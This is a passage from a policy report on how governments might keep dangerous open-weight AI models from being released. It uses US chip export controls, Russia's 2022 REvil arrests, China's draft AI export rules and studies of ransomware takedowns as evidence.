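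Developers have also found legal ways around the controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that the early controls underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The controls also relied too much on the speed of connections between chips, which sellers could understate or adjust after a sale. BIS's new threshold avoids some of these problems by adding up the performance of all the chips a data centre provides, but it covers only chips advanced enough to be controlled.

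Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved each year, 760 chips could do next year what takes 1,520 now. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then have to review many more small and harmless customers.

Chinese developers can also use Chinese chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although American controls were meant to keep China from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres. Making a phone processor is much easier than making hundreds of thousands of training chips, so the phone did not prove that China could replace Nvidia. But every restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation,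 but the company still later released GLM-5.3.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell chips such as the H200 in China case by case instead of refusing them by default. It kept the stricter policy for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so for a while a Chinese developer had a better chance of getting an H200 in China than abroad. If the United States approves many sales in China, Chinese developers will have less need to rent chips.

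Other governments may not cooperate indefinitely. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 chip controls as a bet that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system in May 2025, after protests from companies and allies and too early to test that bet. Singapore is reviewing the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Countries that want to attract data centres could lose business if the licences are slow.

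China can object more directly. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible given what happened in 2025. Ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries that year, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Both governments then suspended their measures, and the remote-access rule could be suspended in the same way.

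Because of these weaknesses, chip controls probably can't stop Chinese developers altogether, but smuggled and Chinese-made chips are more expensive and harder to get in large numbers. A delay of several months is plausible if the controls last and apply to all the leading developers.

The United States could also use the licences to influence what developers publish. Because BIS decides case by case, it could approve a large rental on the condition that the developer test its model and withhold the weights if the model proves dangerous. This would give developers a reward for complying, which sanctions and the Entity List do not. BIS has not announced such a condition. It would be hard to enforce once the developer had finished training and no longer needed the chips for that model, so BIS would have to rely on the threat of denying chips for the next one.

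## When the safe-haven state acts: REvil and China's rules on open weights

The United States can use chip controls to slow Moonshot down, but the Chinese government could forbid the company to publish its weights. Safe-haven states sometimes act against people they usually leave alone. Russia did so in January 2022, when the FSB arrested 14 people it linked to the ransomware gang REvil.

### REvil's attacks and American pressure

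REvil, like LockBit, rented its ransomware to affiliates. The program checked a computer's language settings and stopped if it found Russian or the languages of several neighbouring countries, so nearly all its victims were abroad. In late May 2021 an attack on JBS, the world's largest meat producer, closed slaughterhouses in the United States and Australia, and the company paid $11 million. On 2 July the gang exploited a flaw in Kaseya software that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers, and infected up to 1,500 businesses at once. A Swedish supermarket chain closed hundreds of shops because its tills had stopped working.

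President Biden had already raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June and given him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that attackers should leave alone. Officials from both countries then held regular talks, and the Americans passed on information about particular suspects. A week after the Kaseya attack, Biden warned Putin by phone that the United States would act itself if Russia did not. REvil's websites disappeared four days later, for reasons nobody has explained publicly.

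REvil's sites came back in September. In October Reuters reported that the FBI, US Cyber Command and a foreign partner had broken into the gang's servers. When a gang member restored the sites from a backup, he also restored systems that the investigators already controlled, and REvil shut down again. Police outside Russia had also begun to arrest affiliates, including Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian detained in Poland.

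### The arrests in Russia

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had searched 25 addresses and seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. It said it had acted at the request of the American authorities and that REvil no longer existed. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a Russian trial was the most the United States could hope for. An American official welcomed the raids and said one of the detainees was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had caused fuel shortages on the American East Coast in May 2021.

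The raids did little further damage to REvil, because the October operation had already crippled it. In the weeks after the raids, the security company ReversingLabs kept finding new copies of the ransomware at about the same rate as before, so the FSB had probably missed many of the people still using it. Some researchers suspected that most of the detainees were minor figures. The arrests worried criminals in other Russian gangs, but those gangs kept operating.

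Many observers doubted Russia's motive. Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the announcement. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the raids "ransomware diplomacy", a signal that Russia would keep helping if the United States held back on sanctions. The American official said Washington did not think the arrests were connected to Ukraine. The suspicion seems justified, at least about the timing. The FSB may have needed months and American information to find the suspects, but it could choose when to arrest them, and it had left REvil alone for more than two years.

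The cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In April a Russian security official said the United States had closed the channel for talks on cybersecurity. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in May that the case had stalled for lack of American evidence. Only eight of the 14 people went on trial, on charges over stolen payment cards and malicious software rather than the attacks on JBS and Kaseya.

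In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court gave each of the other four a five-year sentence, then released them for time already served. An American judge had sentenced Vasinskyi to 13 years and seven months.

### China's draft export controls

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

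The first signs of a change came in July 2026, when Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models and that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank, attributes the possible controls to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities.

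On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or a developer's servers. Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry's reasons for the controls include the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

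The draft could restrict models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, listed further thresholds of more than 10²⁶ training calculations and abilities in the world's top ten. It also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately commented (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). If the post is accurate, Beijing has explicitly approved open releases by two of its leading developers.

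Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October. The public comment period for the rest of the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. China has therefore not banned the release of advanced weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began. It does not seem to be publicly known whether the company had to register the model.

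### What the thresholds would catch

Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, so the draft could restrict a similar model in future. Yet K3 did badly in the British and American hacking tests, while GLM-5.3, which did much better at building exploits, is probably much smaller. If it is the same size as GLM-5, it has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, it would reach the computing threshold only after learning from about 417 trillion tokens:

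10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 417 trillion

That is 28 times as many as V3 needed. The two size-based thresholds would therefore almost certainly miss GLM-5.3, the more dangerous model for a company that has not updated its browsers.

The ability-based threshold could cover it, depending on how officials rank models. A ranking by general ability might leave out a model that is unusually good at hacking. A ranking could also restrict a harmless model because it is commercially valuable, and would stop restricting a dangerous model once ten others ranked above it.

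The draft's other provisions would protect Chinese secrets and have even less to do with hacking. They would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry describes the revision of the list as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

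### Openness and control

Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security in AI and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers thought Xi Jinping had settled the matter in a July speech, when he called for more open source and openness. But in the same speech he also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and he ended by demanding better measures against loss of control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise give equal weight to development and security.

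The October draft supports this interpretation, since it combines new restrictions with easier licensing for open source. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted a similar approach, in which China would release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

Webster considers hacking a plausible reason for Beijing to restrict releases. Chinese companies and hospitals also use vulnerable software, and an attacker abroad can use a Chinese model to attack them. He wrote in August, when the leading Chinese models still seemed well behind at hacking. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed that gap, which probably strengthens the argument for restriction.

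He is more sceptical of the common idea that the Communist Party will restrict open models because it fears dissidents. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so someone who used a model to organise opposition would be easy to trace. The best models also need expensive hardware, which is hard to assemble and run unnoticed in China.

Beijing might also want to keep a commercial or military advantage. Foreign rivals can study published weights, build on them and sell the result without paying the developer. As Chinese models improve, publishing their weights gives rivals more that they do not already have.

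China has strong reasons to keep publishing open models. They have put Chinese technology into companies' systems around the world, and some of those companies may later buy Chinese cloud services. Publishing models also helps young AI companies attract investors and staff. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China has also used open models to court other governments. A sudden restriction would hurt this effort most in the poorer countries where DeepSeek has won many users.

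American chip controls give China another reason to support open weights. Webster points out that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, customers can run the models on their own chips. Cheung and Wang similarly describe China's support as a response to its shortage of computing power.

China's draft would let a developer keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model abroad, which would be much safer for other countries than publishing the weights. But the developer would need chips to serve its foreign customers, and the American rule of November 2026 makes large numbers of chips harder to rent. The rule may delay the next Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to publish the weights. The United States could reduce this conflict by licensing chips used only to serve a closed model,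 if inspectors could check that nobody was using them for training.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), also warns that the Chinese government's support for open models is not guaranteed to continue, though it has played a substantial part in their success.

### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety, and the talks began in September. Beforehand, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a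 system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Trump and Xi approved the alert system at the White House a few days later, although Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

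Neither government appears to have announced anything about open weights. The closest item on the agenda is testing before release, when one company still holds the weights. But exchanging test methods does not oblige anyone to run a test or to withhold a model that fails it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent returned from Shenzhen still warning of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and arguing that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

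The alert channel could still help after a release. If Chinese officials learned that criminals were using GLM-5.3 against hospitals, they could warn the United States before the attacks spread. They might hesitate if they expected Washington to punish Z.ai in response.

### Scam centres

The two countries have worked together more closely against scam centres, compounds mostly in Southeast Asia where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in the region in 2024. Chinese citizens have been both victims and forced workers, and China has pressed Myanmar to hand over tens of thousands of suspects since 2023.

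In spring 2026 the US Justice Department announced that police in Dubai, working with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, had arrested more than 270 people and closed at least nine scam centres. The United States and China then disagreed about chips, tariffs and Taiwan, but both had citizens to protect and neither wanted to defend the scammers.

Their cooperation has limits. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, with running scam compounds and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, where American prosecutors cannot reach him. A Chinese government agency had already accused the United States of stealing the bitcoin.

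Cooperation is also easier on scam centres than on AI models. China could help close compounds in Dubai or Myanmar without giving up anything it valued, but restricting open weights would hold back some of its most successful companies.

### When a haven is likely to help

Russia and China could both find the people they were asked to control. AI developers are easier to find, since the FSB had to search for members of REvil, while Moonshot has a known address. Whether a safe-haven state acts is therefore likely to depend more on its own interests than on its ability to act.

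A safe-haven state seems to cooperate longest when its own people are among the victims. REvil avoided Russian computers, so Russia lost little by leaving it alone and had little reason to pursue the case once relations with the United States collapsed. China kept working against scam centres because its own citizens were being robbed and trafficked. Russia likewise arrested two of Aeza's owners over a drug market without needing American pressure. If Country D wants Country A to restrict Heron, the attack-writing model, evidence that Heron can be used to break into A's hospitals may be more persuasive than a complaint about the danger to D's.

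The request also has to be narrow. The Americans gave Moscow information about particular suspects and did not ask it to dismantle all Russian cybercrime. A similar request to Beijing might cover only models that can build working exploits without human help, and might let developers keep selling access to them. China would give up much less than if it ended open releases, though the rule would still require a way to test for that ability. The United States would be in a better position to ask if it applied the same rule to its own developers. Its voluntary reviews apparently don't cover their open models.

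Timing matters more for weights than it did for REvil. The FSB could arrest the gang's members years after their first attacks and still prevent some future crimes, but an order to withhold Heron is useless once people have downloaded it. Country D would need an agreement in place before Heron was finished, perhaps based on tests of closed models with similar abilities.

The main objection is that a government that cooperates for political reasons can stop for the same reasons. Russia's help with REvil lasted about six weeks after the arrests. Beijing could similarly use the release of weights as leverage, approving more releases when Washington tightened chip controls and fewer when it relaxed them. Companies' permission to publish might then depend mostly on the state of trade talks and little on how dangerous their models were.

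Breaking an agreement on weights would probably do less damage than never making one. If China withheld a dangerous model for a year and then let its developer publish it, defenders would have had that year to find and fix flaws using closed models of similar ability. They would need to use the time, because several withheld models could be released at once if the policy changed.

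## Comparing the levers across the ten cases

Researchers have compared several of these levers for ransomware, but apparently not for AI models. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) examines what gangs did after police or governments acted against them.

They started with 12,250 victims whom 134 gangs had named on leak sites up to March 2024. For each gang, they searched the web for five kinds of action: arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, the release of free decryption tools, and takedowns of the leak site. After checking the results against other lists and interviews with 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts, they had 29 operations. They counted a gang as having stopped if it named no more victims after an operation, unless there was evidence that it had come back under a new name.

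In 12 of the 29 cases the gang had already stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. That left 17 cases to judge:

| Action | Cases | Gang continued | Gang stopped | Gang changed its name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryption tool only | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takedown only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
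| Takedown with arrests, a decryption tool or both | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **7** | **2** |

Takedowns have the best record. Five of the eight gangs hit by a takedown stopped, compared with two of the nine that faced only other measures. But the numbers are small, and a gap this large in favour of takedowns would appear about 12% of the time even if they were no better than the other measures.

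We can learn very little about sanctions or cryptocurrency freezes in general from a single case. The gang Cl0p kept operating after police froze ransom money that Maastricht University had paid it. The freeze still helped the university, which got its bitcoin back after the price had risen.

Sanctions also tended to come late. On average, governments imposed them 727 days after a gang named its first victim, by which time the gang's leak site had been inactive for 222 days. Arrests came after 399 days and takedowns after 197. The consultancy S-RM (2025) thinks sanctions do little to limit ransom payments, but Evil Corp's repeated changes of software suggest they can have some effect on a gang that is still active.

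Meurs and colleagues conclude that police action significantly affects ransomware gangs, but their test only shows that the share of gangs that stopped was above zero. It would probably be above zero without any police action, because gangs often shut down on their own. They cite a figure that the average ransomware strain lasted just 70 days in 2022. A fairer test would compare these gangs with similar ones that the police left alone.

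### Gangs that renamed or carried on

Only two of the 17 gangs changed their names after an operation, both following the release of a decryption tool. Meurs and colleagues take this as a sign that little crime moved elsewhere.

That seems too optimistic. Eight other gangs had changed their names before the authorities reached them. The researchers also relied largely on public reports to spot new names. They argue that a gang wants its new name known, since victims pay more readily when they trust the gang to unlock their files. But a gang under sanctions has the opposite incentive, and Evil Corp hid its identity for years. The count also leaves out affiliates who join another gang. Hive, for instance, counts as having stopped, but Hunters International later used its software, which Hive's operators said they had sold.

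According to the study's abstract, gangs that carried on attacked fewer victims afterwards. The totals fell in six of nine before-and-after comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The periods compared also differed greatly in length. LockBit named 1,574 victims before the 2024 seizure and 19 after it, but the data end two weeks later. Black Basta named 382 victims between its appearance in April 2022 and 30 December 2023, when a decryption tool became known, and 42 afterwards. That is about 19 a month before and 20 a month after, so the tool made no visible difference.

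### Small actions and large ones

Meurs and colleagues advise police to prefer frequent small actions to a single large one, and to vary them so that gangs cannot prepare. The advice is plausible, but their data do not show whether it works better, because the study did not compare frequent small operations with rare large ones. They call for more controlled studies.

Better evidence comes from seizures of websites that, for a fee, flood a computer with traffic until it drops off the internet. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of two rounds. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains. Over half the sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses had 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, and the effect lasted at most about six weeks. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. All those sites returned,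 typically within two days, and attacks showed little sign of falling.

A study cited in *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found a similar pattern for botnets. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though those that included a seizure worked best over the long term.

The six-week figure gives a rough idea of how often police would need to act. Suppose an operation cuts attacks by 30% at once and the effect fades evenly over six weeks. The average reduction during that time is 15%, so the operation prevents slightly less than one week's worth of attacks:

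15% × 6 weeks = 0.9 weeks

One such operation a year would reduce the annual total by less than 2%. One every six weeks would reduce it by 15%, if each worked as well as the first. The second round of seizures suggests that later ones may be less effective, although that round was also much smaller. However, Vu and colleagues found signs in online chats that the two rounds together had made users feel less safe and led some operators to quit.

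Continuous pressure can also be cheap. From December 2017 the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

### Four criteria for an operation

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose four criteria for judging an intervention: severity, scope, longevity and reversibility, and signalling value. Counting the gangs that stopped would not distinguish those that closed quietly from those that were publicly humiliated. Smeets and colleagues also separate the effect on one criminal group from the effect on the whole market, and warn against mistaking publicity for impact.

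They illustrate the framework with REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit. The judgements that follow are this report's own, made by applying their criteria to the public evidence.

- **LockBit:** The seizure was severe, since ransom income collapsed, and it sent a strong signal. Its scope was narrow, because ransomware as a whole kept growing.
- **Hive:** The January 2023 operation, which involved 13 countries, lasted longer. Hive never named another victim, though its software survived.
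- **Emotet:** The botnet returned within months, so its takedown does worst on longevity.
- **REvil:** The break-in at its servers was severe, while the Russian arrests that followed were mainly a signal.

Reversibility is the most important of these criteria for model weights, because nobody can undo a release, while hosts and users can undo most actions taken after it.

### The levers side by side

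INTERPOL's *A Comparative Threat Assessment on Counter Ransomware Interventions* (2024) compares nine measures against ransomware and concludes that no single one has been effective. It also warns that some could backfire. Sanctions might provoke a gang into attacking the country that imposed them, and a gang that cannot collect ransoms might sell the stolen data instead.

The table below compares ten levers from the point of view of Country D, which wants to stop Heron, the attack-writing model from Country A. "Before" and "after" refer to the publication of the weights. Evidence is strong if someone measured a clear effect, moderate if something changed but the size or cause is uncertain, and weak if there is little information.

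| Lever | Whose help D needs | When it acts | What the target depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | A country where the suspect lives or travels | Mostly after | Freedom to travel | Strong for stopping individuals, weak for reducing crime overall |
| Sanctions | Only companies D can punish | Before or after | Banks, customers and suppliers within D's reach | Moderate: Evil Corp kept changing its software, but nobody measured its losses |
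| Server seizure | The countries where the servers are | After | Live servers and users' trust | Strong for LockBit, weak for ransomware as a whole |
| Pressure on a host's suppliers | The suppliers or their governments | After | Internet transit, addresses and data centre space | Moderate: spam fell for about four months when McColo lost transit |
| Payment cut-off | Card companies, app stores or cryptocurrency issuers | Before or after | Paying customers | Moderate: Civitai changed its rules, but many models reappeared elsewhere |
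| Market blocking | Internet providers and app stores | After | Customers in D | Weak: DeepSeek's low use in the West has other possible causes |
| Host liability | Hosts that do business in D | After | Chips and lawful customers | None: the American proposal is untested |
| Compute control | Countries that make chips or house data centres | Mostly before | A steady supply of new chips | Weak: only early reports of delays |
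| Possession offence | Nobody, for users in D | After | Nothing | None: Britain's offence was not in force in late July 2026 |
| The safe-haven state's own action | Country A | Best before | Country A's permission to operate | Weak: Russia jailed REvil members, but the cooperation soon ended |

Evidence from outside the ten cases supports several of these ratings. In late 2022 a group of technology companies tried to force Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, off the internet by withdrawing their services. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that the forum had outages for several weeks and then returned with about half its earlier activity and traffic. It concludes that court orders against one supplier after another are unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the site.

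Payment companies can hurt a service quickly, but it may find another way to collect money. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to the attack-for-hire sites. The sites' revenue dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency. The issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze them, though. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) counts more than $1.5 billion frozen in two dollar-linked currencies, USDT and USDC. The issuers made more than 94% of these freezes without a public American sanctions order. But many of the addresses were empty or nearly empty by the time the issuers froze them.

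Blocking is uneven even within one market. The European Union ordered internet providers to block Russian state media in 2022. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) describes tests from May 2023 that found high levels of blocking for one Sputnik website throughout the EU. But the tests found few blocks in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses, when computers used Google's DNS service or, on another test network, a local one. Users can often get around a block by changing a setting.

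A safe-haven state may also act when it suits its foreign policy. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* connects recent Russian detentions and releases of cybercriminals with diplomatic events. In November 2024 Russian police arrested Mikhail Matveev, whom the FBI had wanted since 2023 for his part in Hive and LockBit, as S-RM reports. Arrests like this give other governments some hope of cooperation but little control over when it happens.

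The levers with the strongest evidence mostly act after release and depend on something a published file does not need. Compute control and action by Country A can work before release, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

### Income and live servers

Ransomware gangs operate for profit. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argues that criminals usually innovate because a source of income has closed, less often because a new technology has appeared. Enforcement can therefore change a gang's behaviour by making its current methods unprofitable.

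The results from cybercrime are best read as an upper limit on what the same levers can do to a published file, because a copy of Heron on someone's computer doesn't depend on income or visitors that a seizure could cut off. If seizing a criminal service's domains reduces attacks for six weeks, deleting Heron from a repository is unlikely to achieve more, since people who already have a copy don't need the repository.

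That limit does not apply to a large host. An attack-for-hire site can return in a day, but a host that lost hundreds of expensive chips could stay closed much longer.

Criminals who use Heron for extortion still have to collect and launder the ransom, so police can use the same methods against them as against any other gang. Those methods are less useful against attackers who want to cause damage and don't care about being paid.

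### A company with more to lose

Large AI developers are easier to identify than ransomware gangs. Sanctions on these gangs are delayed partly because investigators need time to find out who runs them. Moonshot's name is public, so a government could sanction it as soon as it decided to.

Sanctions, payment cut-offs and chip controls could therefore do more damage to a developer than to a gang, but it is less certain that the damage would persuade a developer to keep its weights private. DeepSeek made only small concessions abroad, and Anthropic switched off its models on the orders of its own government. No developer in the ten cases withheld weights because a foreign state demanded it.

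A developer would have to weigh the value of publishing against the likely cost. Suppose that publishing Heron would bring its developer $200 million in later business, and that sanctions would cost it $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it would withhold the weights only if it thought the chance of sanctions was above 20%:

$200 million ÷ $1 billion = 20%

A threat that D rarely carries out might not reach that level, however large the penalty. D would also have to make the threat before publication. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who uploads a modified version anonymously and has no foreign business to lose.

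### A state that can retaliate

The more business a developer does abroad, the more it can lose under D. But a successful developer is also more valuable to its government, which is then more likely to defend it, as China defended Huawei after Meng Wanzhou's arrest.

The ransomware studies give little idea of how governments behave under this kind of pressure. The United States took part in 20 of the 29 operations that Meurs and colleagues list. All of them targeted criminals, and Russia did not treat a raid on a gang's servers as an attack on its economy.

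Such studies also measure only the levers that governments chose to use. A government may decide not to use any against a Chinese AI developer. The United States, for example, could have put Moonshot on the Entity List but apparently has not. A smaller country would have more reason to hesitate, since it could suffer more from a trade dispute and do less harm in return.

A possession offence would probably provoke less retaliation from Country A than the arrest of an executive. It applies to people in D and can cover dangerous models from every country, including D's own, so Country A would have less reason to see it as hostile. It also puts the least pressure on the developer.

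### Many chances or only one

An objection to learning from cybercrime is that police get many attempts at a gang, since each of its attacks can leave evidence, whereas a single release of a dangerous enough model could do irreparable harm. Authorities acted against REvil five times before it changed its name, by Meurs and colleagues' count. The pace is not slowing. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its list of government measures.

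A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the police have a 10% chance of closing a gang each time they try, and that the attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Now suppose that a control on weights works 90% of the time, and that developers finish ten models with the same dangerous ability. The chance that the control stops all ten is:

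0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The control is nine times as reliable as a single police operation, but it is still more likely than not to fail, because a single published copy defeats it. Police can also learn from their mistakes, as the NCA did when it drew on research into earlier operations for its warnings to users of attack-for-hire sites. If a control fails, a later attempt cannot contain the model that has already got out.

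The objection is only partly right for hacking models. The harm from Heron's release would come through many separate attacks, and after each one the police could look for the attacker and software companies could fix the flaw. Open models also trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders time to prepare.

The objection is much stronger for a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe, for example by making a new disease that spreads easily. Arresting that person afterwards would not stop the disease. Seizing servers, blocking websites and punishing possession would help only if they stopped the first user who meant to do it. The long record of action against ransomware offers little guidance here, because it mostly concerns repeated crimes that victims survive.

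*Future Trajectories of Ransomware and Government Countermeasures* (Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, 2026) describes a "persistent disruption equilibrium" as one possible future for ransomware between 2026 and 2029. Governments might accept such an endless contest with ransomware gangs, and perhaps with people who use Heron for extortion, but they could not accept it for a model that might cause a catastrophe the first time someone misused it.

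Governments would have to prevent the release of such a model, so they cannot safely learn which controls work by waiting for some to fail. They can test some controls on less dangerous models first. Over the next year or two, the American rule on rented chips will show whether restrictions delay Chinese releases. If the Chinese government adopts its export rules, they will show whether it ever tells a leading developer to keep its weights private.
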